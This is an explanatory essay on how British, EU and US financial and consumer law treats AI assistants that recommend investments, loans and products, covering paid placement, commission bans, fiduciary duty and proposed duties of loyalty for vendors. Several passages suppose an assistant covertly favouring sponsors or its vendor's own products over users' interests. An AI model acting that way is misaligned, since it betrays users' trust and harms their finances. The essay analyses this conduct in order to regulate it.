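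A vendor could make two legal arguments that a general assistant's answers aren't regulated advice. The first is that British law exempts advice in periodicals, broadcasts and regularly updated information services whose principal purpose is neither to give investment advice nor to lead people to invest. A general assistant has no such principal purpose, though it is debatable whether a private chat counts as one of these services. The second is that the vendor isn't in the business of advising. Mills considers this point unsettled and wants lawyers to examine how the business test applies to general-purpose tools.

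In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026) is blunter. He is a solicitor who put requests for specific financial advice to several widely available models. He thinks the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny", though he concedes that there are genuine legal complications. His reading of the law seems stronger than the FCA's whenever an assistant names a fund and says it suits the user. The FCA's position is easier to defend as policy, because only about 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, according to Mills. An assistant that refused every question about investing would leave many of the others with less help than they have now.

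### Targeted support and financial promotions

Since April 2026, British firms with the FCA's permission have been able to offer "targeted support", which sits between general guidance and full advice. A firm can suggest a product that suits a group of people with common characteristics, such as savers who hold a lot of cash and have decades until retirement. It doesn't have to assess each person's circumstances in full.

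Oddly, an unlicensed assistant may therefore tailor its answer to our investor's exact income and goals, while a pension company offering targeted support may tell them only what suits people like them. Licensed firms complained to Mills that they cannot offer similarly personal help. He suggests reconsidering targeted support later, if AI becomes more capable and makes fewer errors, so that firms can make it more individual.

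When a company pays to influence a recommendation, the rules on financial promotions may matter more than the definition of advice. In Britain, a business without a licence may not communicate an invitation or inducement to invest unless a licensed firm has approved it or an exemption applies. This rule applies even if the message is not personal. A favourable mention that a fund manager has paid for therefore looks very much like an inducement, whether or not the assistant knows the investor's age. The vendor would find it hard to claim that it was a mere conduit for the fund manager's message, because its own model generated the wording.

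The same rule can apply to a fund manager that pays the vendor nothing but publishes many web pages for assistants to quote, because those pages may be promotions. It is less useful against an assistant that repeats them in good faith, because neutral information isn't an inducement. A court would have to decide whether the assistant had turned the sales pitch into neutral information or merely repeated it.

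### What the FCA plans to do

Mills received 140 written submissions and reported in July 2026. He had not seen technology companies trying to make financial services a core business, but he warned that subscriptions, referral fees, paid placement and "preferential routing" could establish something like regulated advice outside the regulatory perimeter before regulators adapt. He recommended that the FCA complete a review of general-purpose assistants within three to six months, or by early January 2027 at the latest.

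Mills also suggested intermediate measures. Under the Designated Activities Regime, the Treasury can subject a specific activity to rules without requiring full authorisation. Paid investment recommendations would be a natural candidate. In the longer term, he wants the FCA to seek direct powers under that regime and under the consumer law that the Competition and Markets Authority now enforces.

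The FCA has been more receptive to the review than to the new powers. In an October speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, its chief data, information and intelligence officer announced that the agency was working six of Mills's seven recommendations into its existing plans (Rusu, 2026). Three days later, the FCA's head of consumer investments stressed that it would not advocate new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

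Grice (2026) reported in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* that Rusu asked assistant vendors for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". The FCA set no deadline.

Industry reactions to the Mills Review were mostly favourable. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and advisers, asks for a level playing field for regulated firms. Its complaint is accurate, though partly self-interested, since its members compete with free assistants. Jonathan Herbst of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that the review proposes no immediate crackdown on large technology companies.

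Mills mentions a supervisory toolkit on AI published in 2026 by IOSCO, the global association of securities regulators, but finds that international bodies are not yet trying to set comprehensive standards.

### Finance features and disclaimers

Assistants are gaining features for personal finance, which weakens the argument that they are general tools that happen to get questions about money. Perplexity has a finance section with market data and company research. In November 2025 Intuit, which owns the tax program TurboTax and the credit comparison service Credit Karma, agreed with OpenAI to bring its apps into ChatGPT, where users can let the apps use their financial data.

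Investment law doesn't cover many of the financial products an assistant might recommend. Credit Karma earns money from lenders when its users take out cards and loans. Those products aren't securities, so neither the Advisers Act nor MiFID II covers a recommendation of one. The same is true of payday loans, which most assistants in the experiments promoted when instructed to. Britain regulates debt advice and mortgage advice separately, and Mills finds the same uncertainty about assistants under those rules.

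Vendors use their terms to try to keep all of this outside the scope of the law. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms forbade users to rely on Claude for buying or selling securities and stated that the company was not a registered investment adviser. Google's terms for generative AI tell users not to rely on it for financial advice. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. OpenAI's rule applies to users of its models, although in our example the model tailors the advice.

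A disclaimer has only a limited effect on whether an answer counts as regulated advice. In the United States it helps to show that the vendor doesn't present itself as an adviser, but that is only one factor the SEC's staff consider, and the Advisers Act voids any agreement to waive its protections. ESMA's predecessor wrote in 2010 that if a firm tells a client that a product would suit their needs, adding that this isn't advice is unlikely to change what the firm has done. British law also defines the activity by what the firm communicates. A disclaimer therefore helps less when the assistant has used the investor's age and income to choose a fund than when its answer was already close to general information.

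Rusu's disclaimers would also tell people that they are unprotected, which many don't know. The FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them, and 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. According to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*, 32% expected compensation from Britain's financial compensation scheme or ombudsman if the advice went wrong, and 38% would happily invest on the basis of an AI's output alone. In a separate survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% correctly answered that someone advised by a general-purpose tool would have no formal route to recourse.

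A good disclaimer could correct that belief, but it would not fix a biased recommendation, and the e-book experiments give little reason to expect that a warning would change people's choices. A line such as "this is not financial advice" may leave the investor thinking that the answer is cautious but impartial, unless the line also mentions payment.

### The licensing gap

Suppose our investor asks two assistants built on the same model the same question. A licensed investment firm runs one, and a general vendor with no financial licence runs the other. Both recommend the same fund, and the fund's manager has paid for both mentions.

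The licensed firm is responsible for the recommendation, and regulators can inspect its records. It can't blame its supplier, because the FCA holds firms responsible for AI services they buy. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives such firms examples of good and poor practice, though these add no new requirements. O'Hanlon's *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026) reports that in November the FCA also told firms to communicate transparently when they use AI agents. If the firm breaks its duties, a British customer can usually complain to the ombudsman.

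The general vendor has none of these obligations as long as regulators treat it as outside financial regulation. The investor would have to rely on consumer law, and would first need to discover the payment. We can call this difference in protection for the same advice the licensing gap. It exists partly because of how legislators defined advice and partly because regulators have chosen not to test whether those definitions cover general assistants. A court or regulator could narrow the gap without new legislation, at least for answers that recommend a named investment to a particular person.

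Apps inside assistants complicate the comparison, because the assistant's vendor and a licensed firm may both take part in one conversation. Our investor might ask ChatGPT where to invest, and ChatGPT might pass them to a licensed firm's app. The firm would owe its duties from then on, but the vendor would already have chosen which firm to suggest. If the vendor earned a referral fee, the fee could influence that choice even if the later advice complied with the rules. British law regulates some introductions as "arranging" investments, and Mills wants the FCA's review to cover how those rules apply when an assistant handles the whole process.

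## What must a financial adviser do about conflicts of interest?

A regulated financial adviser usually has to do more than disclose a conflict of interest. Depending on the country and the service, the adviser may have to obtain the client's consent, show that the recommendation still suits the client, or refuse the payment that creates the conflict.

Suppose a licensed firm runs the assistant that our 34-year-old investor asks how to invest $10,000. It can recommend either of two index funds that hold almost the same shares. One charges 0.1% a year and pays the firm nothing. The other charges 0.6%, and its manager pays the firm $40 a year for each client who picks it. If both funds earn 5% a year before charges, the more expensive fund would leave the investor with roughly $6,000 less at 65.

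| Rule, from strictest to loosest | Whom it covers | Can the firm keep the $40? |
|---|---|---|
| British commission ban | Firms that recommend funds to retail clients | No |
| EU ban for independent advice | Firms that call their advice independent | No |
| EU rule for other investment advice | Firms that make no such claim | Only if the payment improves the service and the firm discloses it |
| US fiduciary duty | Investment advisers | Yes, with informed consent, if the advice is still in the client's best interest |
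| US Regulation Best Interest | Brokers who make recommendations to retail customers | Yes, with disclosure, if the advice is still in the customer's best interest |
| Section 17(b) of the US Securities Act | Anyone whom an issuer, underwriter or dealer pays to describe a security | Yes, if the firm discloses the payment and its amount |

The order is approximate because the looser rules often cover more people. Section 17(b), at the bottom, is the only rule that applies even if the firm is neither an adviser nor a broker.

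### Where advisers must refuse commission

Since the end of 2012, British firms that recommend funds to retail clients have had to charge those clients directly instead of taking commission from fund managers. The firm in our example would have to refuse the $40, even if it told the investor about the payment. Regulators introduced the ban because commission gave advisers a reason to prefer the products that paid them most, and clients who thought advice was free couldn't see what it cost them.

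The EU's ban is narrower. Under MiFID II, a firm that describes its advice as independent must compare a wide enough range of products and can't keep payments from third parties, apart from minor benefits such as a place at a conference. If a fund manager sends money anyway, the firm must pass it on to the client. But a firm can avoid the ban by telling clients that its advice is not independent. An app that called itself "your independent guide to investing" couldn't keep the $40, but might be able to if it didn't make that claim.

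Firms outside the ban can keep a commission, which EU law calls an inducement, only if it improves the quality of the service and doesn't interfere with their duty to act in the client's best interests. They must also disclose the amount. A firm might justify taking commission by giving clients access to funds from many providers. Earning more from one fund than from another is harder to justify, because the assistant does the same work whichever fund the investor picks.

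The EU's rules for insurance are looser. A firm that sells insurance policies with an investment element may take commission that doesn't improve its service, as long as the commission doesn't harm the service. But the firm may not adopt a pay arrangement that encourages it to recommend one policy when another would better meet the customer's needs. An AI assistant programmed to prefer the insurer that pays the most commission would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

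In May 2023 the European Commission proposed extending the ban on inducements to many sales made without advice, in its Retail Investment Strategy package. National governments dropped the extension from their negotiating position in June 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Council of European Union adopts its negotiating position on retail investment package*. The deal they reached with the European Parliament in December 2025 did not restore it. Roux (2026) reported that June, in *EU retail investment deal approved by national ambassadors*, that the ambassadors had approved the final text and Parliament still had to confirm it.

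The package instead focuses more on whether a product is worth its price. Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* explains that firms that make or sell investment products will have to compare them with similar products, while insurance firms will use benchmarks set by supervisors. This could help our investor more than a disclosure would, because the firm would have to account for the 0.6% charge even if the investor never noticed the commission. The rules are unlikely to apply before late 2028, according to *Retail Investment Strategy* by the Luxembourg bankers' association, ABBL.

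### Britain's Consumer Duty

A commission ban doesn't help when a firm recommends its own fund, because no outsider is paying the firm a commission. The FCA's Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, also covers that case. Firms must act in good faith towards retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm and support their financial objectives. They must also make sure that a product's price is reasonable for what it offers. If a firm's assistant recommended the firm's own fund, which charges 0.6%, over a nearly identical one that charges 0.1%, the firm would struggle to show that its price was reasonable.

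The Duty also requires firms to communicate in a way customers can understand, and to test important messages where appropriate. If a firm's tests showed that most users missed a "we earn more from this fund" notice, the firm couldn't treat the notice as sufficient. But the Duty is not a fiduciary duty, and firms may still profit from their customers.

Travers Smith's *Consumer Duty* (2026) explains that firms throughout the distribution chain must consider outcomes for the retail customer at the end of it. The FCA might therefore hold a licensed fund manager responsible for paying the vendor of an unlicensed AI assistant to push the manager's fund, even if the vendor was outside financial regulation.

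The FCA relies on the Duty and other existing rules instead of writing AI-specific ones, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. In December 2025, some firms asked for defined standards on AI in mortgage advice, and the FCA replied that its existing frameworks could manage the risks (Tuahene, 2025, *Consumer Duty and SM&CR already able to manage AI advice risks*). In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded that regulators weren't doing enough.

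The FCA's general standard can apply to technology that nobody foresaw, but firms may not know what it requires. Freshfields (2026), another law firm, notes that the FCA itself still has to consider what "good outcomes" means when people delegate financial decisions to AI agents. If an agent moves the investor's money into the more expensive fund, the investor may never compare the two funds and may therefore have no reason to complain.

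### Fiduciary duty and informed consent

American law lets an investment adviser keep the $40 on certain conditions. Most of them go back to *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), a case about the publisher of an investment newsletter. In 1960 the publisher repeatedly bought shares shortly before recommending them to about 5,000 subscribers, then sold at a profit when the price rose. The Supreme Court held that the publisher had to disclose this practice, and that the SEC didn't have to prove that the publisher intended to harm subscribers or that they lost money.

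The Court found that Congress had wanted "to eliminate, or at least to expose" conflicts that might bias an adviser, "consciously or unconsciously". The word "unconsciously" is relevant to software because an assistant trained partly on sales revenue could start recommending the more expensive fund without anyone at the firm having decided that it should. The firm would still have a conflict to disclose, and a lack of intent would not necessarily protect it, since one of the Advisers Act's fraud provisions requires only negligence.

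The SEC explained in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) that an adviser, as a fiduciary, owes its clients a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care includes giving advice in the client's best interest, and the duty of loyalty forbids the adviser from putting its own interests ahead of the client's. To satisfy the duty of loyalty, the adviser must either eliminate a conflict or disclose it fully and fairly enough for the client to give informed consent.

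The disclosure has to be specific. An adviser that already receives payments can't say only that it "may" receive them. In 2016 the SEC found against the Robare Group, an adviser that had disclosed that it might receive a type of compensation it already had an arrangement to receive. On that reasoning, "we may earn money from our partners" would not be enough in our example. The assistant would have to say that the firm earns $40 a year if the investor picks the second fund and nothing for the first. A firm whose assistant recommends only its affiliates' funds should disclose that limit too.

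A client may consent simply by staying with the adviser after receiving the disclosure, and the adviser need not check that each client has understood it. However, an adviser can't rely on consent if it knew or should have known that the client did not understand the conflict. This exception could become important for AI assistants, because most people in the e-book experiments who got both a label and a warning still reported no bias. A firm with similar results from its own users could hardly assume that those users had given informed consent.

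If a conflict is too complex to explain to an ordinary client, the SEC expects the adviser to eliminate it or reduce it until they can explain it. An adviser can explain a fixed payment of $40, but may not be able to explain a model that weighs hundreds of signals, including the firm's expected profit.

Even valid consent doesn't allow an adviser to give bad advice. The SEC treats disclosure and consent as a way to satisfy the duty of loyalty, but the adviser must still act in the client's best interest. Advisers don't always have to recommend the cheapest product, since a more expensive one may be better. But the two funds in our example hold almost the same shares, so the firm would probably breach its duty by recommending the more expensive one unless it had another good reason, even if the investor had agreed to the payment.

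The duty of care also protects clients when nobody has paid the firm. An adviser must investigate an investment well enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. If the firm's AI assistant recommended a fund because the fund's manager had filled the web with flattering pages, the firm would have no conflict to disclose, but it might still have failed to investigate the fund properly.

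### How Schwab's robo-adviser made money from cash

The SEC has already applied these principles to an algorithm that benefited its owner. Charles Schwab, a brokerage company, advertised its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, as having no advisory or hidden fees. But the program kept part of every portfolio in cash. Schwab moved that cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

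A service without a fee could still bring in money from every account. As an illustration, if a client with $10,000 had $1,000 in cash, and the bank earned 3% on it and paid the client 0.5%, Schwab would have made $25 a year. The client would also have missed whatever the $1,000 could have earned in shares or bonds.

From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab's official disclosures attributed the amount of cash to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" and said the program would seek "optimal return[s]". According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's own analyses showed that the cash would make clients less money under most market conditions, without lowering their risk. The SEC's enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, said the amount "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

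In June 2022, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to settle the charges. About $52 million of this was forfeited profit and interest, and $135 million was a penalty, with the money going to harmed clients. The subsidiaries also accepted a censure and an order not to break the law again, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures and marketing. They neither admitted nor denied the findings, so no court tested the SEC's account.

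Schwab defended the product in a statement reprinted in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* (2022), saying it was proud of letting investors skip the advisory fee if Schwab could keep part of their money in cash. That is a reasonable offer, and some clients would no doubt have accepted it. The SEC objected that Schwab had described the cash as an investment decision, which left clients unable to judge the offer. The arrangement continued after the settlement. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* ends with a notice urging customers to understand the role of cash and how the company earns income from it.

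Schwab's program could set up a portfolio without giving clients false information, because the commercial aim was already built into the cash allocation. A steered assistant could work in much the same way, with a similar aim hidden in its system prompt or ranking formula. Clients would also have had difficulty proving the case themselves, since the most damaging evidence came from the company's own analyses.

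Private lawsuits are a weak alternative to an SEC case. A federal judge in California dismissed a class action over the same product six days before the settlement, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading 'No Hidden Fee' Ads* (2022). Under a 1979 Supreme Court decision, clients can ask a court to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and order a refund, but they can't sue for damages under the Advisers Act. Our investor would have to rely mainly on the SEC or on a state-law claim.

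### Regulation Best Interest

Brokers, who carry out trades and often earn a commission on each one, follow a separate rule, Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019. A broker that recommends an investment to a retail customer must act in the customer's best interest at that moment and may not put its own interest first. It must also disclose the important facts about its conflicts, take reasonable care over the recommendation, and have written policies for handling conflicts.

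A broker could therefore keep the $40 if its assistant disclosed the payment and had a good reason to recommend the more expensive fund. Unlike an investment adviser, the broker wouldn't need the investor's informed consent, and it generally has no duty to monitor the investment. But Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said that neither brokers nor advisers can address these conflicts "through disclosure alone" (quoted in Jim Hamilton's blog, 2023).

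The SEC wrote part of the rule with human salespeople in mind. Brokers must reduce any conflict that gives an individual employee a reason to put the firm's interest, or the employee's own, ahead of the customer's. They must also end sales contests and bonuses tied to selling particular securities within a limited period. Because these provisions address employees' incentives, they may not apply if an AI assistant makes the recommendation with no employee involved. The broker must still disclose its own conflict and meet the general best-interest standard, but it could instruct software to generate revenue in ways that it would have to discourage among its staff.

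### The SEC's plan for conflicted algorithms

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have closed this gap, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*. It would have required advisers and brokers to check whether any technology they used to interact with investors put the firm's interests first and, if so, to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. *Danger, Does Not Compute*, a summary by the law firm DarrowEverett, notes that the proposal covered chatbots, phone notifications and targeted advertising as well as computer-generated advice, and that disclosing the conflict and getting the investor's consent would not have been enough.

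The firm in our example could have complied by refusing the $40, or perhaps by keeping the payment from affecting which fund the assistant recommended. Simply telling the investor about the payment would not have been enough. The SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*, in which Gensler explained the plan, adds that firms would have had to keep records of their compliance, which examiners could have checked.

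The SEC doubted that disclosure could keep up with the technology. A program can interact with huge numbers of investors, learn how each one behaves and change its approach as it learns. An accurate disclosure might then be long, technical and soon out of date.

InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC rule on data analytics praised by consumer groups, ripped by industry* reports that the commissioners approved the proposal by three votes to two, and that consumer groups supported it while the industry opposed it. One of the two dissenters, Peirce (2023), in *Through the Looking Glass*, accused the SEC of hostility to technology and of losing faith in "the power of disclosure", and argued that informed investors can think for themselves. The other, Uyeda (2023), disputed that a vague reference in a proposal gives the public enough notice of what a final rule might contain.

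Trade associations went further, calling the plan "unnecessary, inadequately reasoned, and fatally flawed" in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trades Letter to SEC on Predictive Data Analytics Proposal*. According to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*, the Insured Retirement Institute, which represents companies that sell retirement products, argued that broad and prescriptive requirements would discourage innovation and make it harder to serve clients.

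The complaint about breadth was a good one, because the proposal defined the technology so widely that it could have covered a spreadsheet that forecasts returns. A firm might have had to review many harmless tools to find a few harmful ones. A rule limited to systems that make personal recommendations and use the firm's own revenue as an input would have met much of this objection. Peirce's defence of disclosure looks weaker for assistants, since the experiments found that many users don't take in a label even when it is in front of them.

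The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025. In *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the agency stated that it did not intend to issue a final rule and would start again with a new proposal if it returned to the subject. It doesn't appear to have done so, which leaves advisers with the fiduciary duty and brokers with Regulation Best Interest, both of which still apply to recommendations made by software. The withdrawn proposal would have required firms to remove conflicts that they could otherwise disclose, and it would have more clearly covered nudges and notifications that fall short of a recommendation.

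### Steering towards loans and credit cards

Loans and credit cards aren't securities, so neither of those duties covers an assistant that earns more from one lender than from another. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, tried to deal with companies steering customers toward lenders that pay them more in a 2024 circular, *Preferencing and steering practices by digital intermediaries*. The circular covered comparison websites, apps and chatbots, as well as companies that sell lenders the details of likely borrowers.

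The circular relied on a ban on "abusive" practices in the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010. One part of that ban prohibits a company from taking "unreasonable advantage" of a consumer's reasonable reliance on it to act in the consumer's interests. A company can therefore break the law by exploiting a consumer's trust, even if it hasn't deceived them.

Consumers' reliance on a company can be reasonable because the company claims to be objective, or because of the service it performs. According to the CFPB, people may reasonably rely on a tool that asks about their needs and then "matches" them with a product. An assistant that asks about someone's income and debts before recommending a loan does this. Evidence that users don't realise money affects the recommendations also helps to establish reasonable reliance, so the low detection rates in the experiments would be useful.

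A company can take unreasonable advantage of that reliance by favouring its own product or one that pays it more. In one of the CFPB's examples, a lender pays a comparison tool only if it brings in at least 1,000 applications in 14 days, and on day 13 the tool starts steering people towards that lender. In another, a chatbot asks users about their preferences but presents a product that pays the company more as their match. The circular did not cover banner ads that a company keeps clearly apart from its recommendations. The CFPB was less concerned about companies that took payment but ignored it when choosing what to recommend.

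The Act applies only to certain companies, but its list of financial services includes advising consumers on their individual financial matters. It exempts securities services from firms that securities regulators already supervise. A general vendor has no such supervisor, so the Act could cover it when its assistant recommends a payday loan to someone who has described their debts, and arguably even when the assistant recommends a fund. No court seems to have considered either argument.

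On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew the circular and 66 other guidance documents, including its 2023 policy statement on abusive practices. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives three reasons: the agency wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back its own enforcement and so needed less guidance, and it believed nobody had a strong claim to rely on nonbinding documents. The agency did not say that the circular had misread the ban on abusive practices.

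The ban itself remains in force, because an agency can't repeal a statute. The CFPB acknowledged in the same notice that state attorneys general can still sue under the Act. Three days later, the CFPB rescinded an earlier interpretation that had recognised almost no limits on that power, according to RegReport's *CFPB rescinds interpretive rule on states’ enforcement of CFPA* (2025). A state could still use the circular's reasoning, but a court would not have to defer to it. The National Consumer Law Center explains how lawyers can keep using the withdrawn documents in consumer cases in an article updated that month (NCLC, 2025).

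The meaning of "abusive" may soon change too. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026) reports that the CFPB was considering a rule to clarify the term and expected to take a first step in November 2026. It also planned to reconsider the remaining parts of its 2017 payday lending rule. A bill published by the House Financial Services Committee contains a section on "undefined descriptions of abusive acts and practices". A narrower definition would matter most to borrowers in financial trouble.

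### Paid promotion by people who aren't advisers

Section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933 applies even if a vendor successfully argues that it is not an adviser. It covers anyone who publishes or circulates a description of a security in return for payment from the security's issuer, an underwriter or a dealer. That person must disclose the payment and its amount.

The duty to state the amount makes this rule stricter than the FTC's Endorsement Guides in one respect. In 2021 Kim Kardashian promoted a crypto token called EMAX on Instagram and marked the post as an ad, but did not disclose that she was paid $250,000 for it. The SEC treated the token as a security, and Kardashian agreed in 2022 to pay $1.26 million without admitting or denying the findings. A "Sponsored" tag beside a fund in an assistant's answer would also be inadequate, because it would not state the amount paid.

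The provision lists letters and communications alongside newspapers and advertisements, so a vendor's argument that it hasn't published or circulated a private answer to one person seems weak. The vendor would have a better argument if the money came from someone other than an issuer, underwriter or dealer, because such payments count only if they come indirectly from one of those three.

Section 17(b) requires only disclosure, so the vendor need not consider whether the fund suits the investor or whether a cheaper one exists. If a fund manager only writes web pages for assistants to find and pays the vendor nothing, the vendor has nothing to disclose. However, a marketing agency that the fund pays to write those pages would have to disclose that payment in the pages.

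### Disclosure, consent or prohibition?

These rules rest on different views of what clients can do with information. Defenders of disclosure, such as Peirce, think people who know about a payment can take it into account. Disclosure also leaves investors free to choose how they pay, which Schwab's customers might have valued. But an investor who learns about the $40 still has to work out how much less to trust the recommendation, and can't do that without knowing about the cheaper fund.

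Consent gives the client a chance to refuse. In its 2019 interpretation, the SEC preferred a general principle to detailed rules because advisers offer many kinds of service. It also kept the adviser's duty to act in a client's best interest, even when the client agrees to something they shouldn't. But consent in a chat window may mean very little, because people click through terms every day, and someone who has asked a quick question about investing is unlikely to read several paragraphs on how the firm earns its money.

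Under EU rules, investment firms must first try to prevent conflicts from harming clients and may use disclosure only as a last resort. Britain's commission ban goes further by removing the payment, so clients are protected whether or not they notice a conflict.

The main objection to a ban is that fewer people may get advice. InsuranceNewsNet quotes an industry argument that almost all small investors in the United States get their advice through brokers, and that stricter rules would push firms towards fee-based services that those investors can't easily afford. Britain may be an example, since few consumers there use traditional advice, but that alone doesn't show that the ban is the cause. The objection is less convincing for AI assistants, because a human adviser may need an hour to understand a client with $10,000 to invest, while another answer from an assistant costs its vendor very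 little. A subscription or a clearly separate ad could pay for that answer without giving the vendor a reason to favour one fund.

Banning commission would not remove every conflict. Schwab earned money from clients' cash through its own bank, so it needed no commission from an outside fund manager. An AI vendor could similarly profit from recommending its own funds, so a regulator would have to examine how the assistant chooses products as well as who pays for them.

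## Should every assistant owe its users a duty of loyalty?

A licensed adviser who recommends a fund to an investor owes that investor a duty of loyalty. A general assistant may know the same person's salary, debts and health worries, yet its vendor usually has no such duty. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that when a user's interests conflict with an advertiser's, a conversational agent could put the advertiser first without the user knowing. Greenwood (2026) notes in *Loyal Agent Evals* that vendors generally do not agree in their consumer terms to act as fiduciaries.

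Several scholars argue that a vendor whose assistant knows its users well and acts as their trusted adviser should have to serve their interests on every subject, including which vacuum to buy. Disclosing a payment would then not excuse a biased answer.

### From personal data to advice

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, made an early version of the argument on his blog, Balkinization (2014). He called online companies "information fiduciaries" because, like doctors and lawyers, they learn sensitive things about people who have to trust them. He argued that they should therefore not use that information against those people. In *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain*, Balkin adds that such companies "may not act like con artists", who win people's trust and then betray it for gain. This duty would apply regardless of what a company's privacy policy says. But Balkin does not think that a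 free service funded by targeted ads breaches the duty in itself.

If an assistant remembered a user's fear of allergies and exploited it to sell an overpriced vacuum, its vendor would breach Balkin's duty, whether the vacuum was its own or a sponsor's. Balkin's theory applies less clearly when a system prompt promotes the same vacuum to everyone, because that requires no personal data. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog propose a duty that covers how companies design their products as well as how they use data. A system prompt is a design choice, so their version would cover both cases more easily.

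Other scholars start from the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, such as a buyer's broker. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that such an agent must act loyally for the benefit of the person they represent (the principal). Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), imagine an AI agent that picks a $450 offer over a $425 one because of a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. All the benefits of an agent's work are supposed to go to the principal, so a buyer's agent who secretly took a $40 commission on a vacuum would normally have to give it to the buyer.

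It is less clear how the law would impose the duty on AI vendors. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) think courts are unlikely to impose it under agency law, which requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. They want Congress to create a duty for companies whose AI agents act with authority delegated by users, starting with fields such as health and finance. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks argues that courts can start now by examining how a company markets and designs its system and how users rely on it.

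Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives a philosophical reason for treating ordinary assistants this way. A fiduciary is someone who has undertaken to act in another person's interest. Lange argues that a developer can do this by building an assistant that seems attentive and invites people to rely on it. The developer of a general assistant would therefore owe a duty to someone who has used it for months and entrusted it with personal details. The developer could breach that duty even if the user suffered no harm.

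| Proposal | The vendor favours its own vacuum | A manufacturer pays the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Balkin | Forbidden if it betrays users' trust at their expense | The same, but targeted ads are allowed |
| Richards and Hartzog | Forbidden if it conflicts with users' best interests | The same |
| Riedl and Desai | A breach if a human agent did it | A breach if a human agent did it |
| Marks | Forbidden as self-dealing | Forbidden as a kickback |
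| Genasci Smith and colleagues | Forbidden if it materially undermines the user's interests | The same, and the vendor must disclose the payment |

Genasci Smith and colleagues' main example of the first case is Alexa for Shopping, an Amazon agent that can also buy from competing websites. They report that the company does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives.

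A bill before the US Senate comes closest to putting these ideas into law. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, and it is pending in committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The June draft, Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), forbids an agent to act in a way that will benefit it "to the detriment of the user", cause foreseeable harm or defy the user's reasonable expectations. Users could not waive these duties, even by consenting. But the draft covers agents that users authorise to deal with large online platforms for them. It would cover an agent that bought the vacuum on Amazon, but probably not an assistant that only recommended it.

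### Can a company be loyal to users and shareholders?

The best-known critique is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School. They doubt that the concept can solve the problems Balkin describes. In *Symposium*, a summary of the essay, they explain that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders, and that what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. As long as advertisers are the only paying customers, the company has little economic reason to put users first.

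Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that a duty of loyalty to users would not legally conflict with directors' duties to shareholders. Under Delaware law, directors must pursue profit within the law, and they can be personally liable if they deliberately make the company break the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors would therefore have to comply even if this reduced profit. Tuch adds that financial companies have long owed duties to both clients and shareholders without courts finding this unworkable.

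Tuch seems right about the law, but a vendor that earns more from a sponsored vacuum will still be tempted to have its assistant recommend it, and a breach would be hard to detect. However, that temptation is the reason for having a duty, and the difficulty of detecting breaches is an argument for enforcing it strictly.

Khan and Pozen also object that Facebook is unlike a doctor or lawyer because it supplies access to a network, not expert judgment, and doesn't need most of the personal data it takes. This objection is much weaker for assistants, which give individual advice and can't recommend a vacuum for a small flat with a dog unless the user mentions both. Marks thinks that the original proposal failed because platforms lacked the defined purpose, delegation and trust that fiduciary law requires, and that companies now market AI systems in ways that create all three.

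Another worry, raised by Khan and Pozen, is that lawmakers who adopt fiduciary duties will neglect the market power and business models behind the harm. *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary*, a reply published by the LPE Project, accepts that the fiduciary concept is not useful for many other problems with platforms but considers it a good starting point for thinking about platforms' recommendations.

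### Whose idea of the user's interest?

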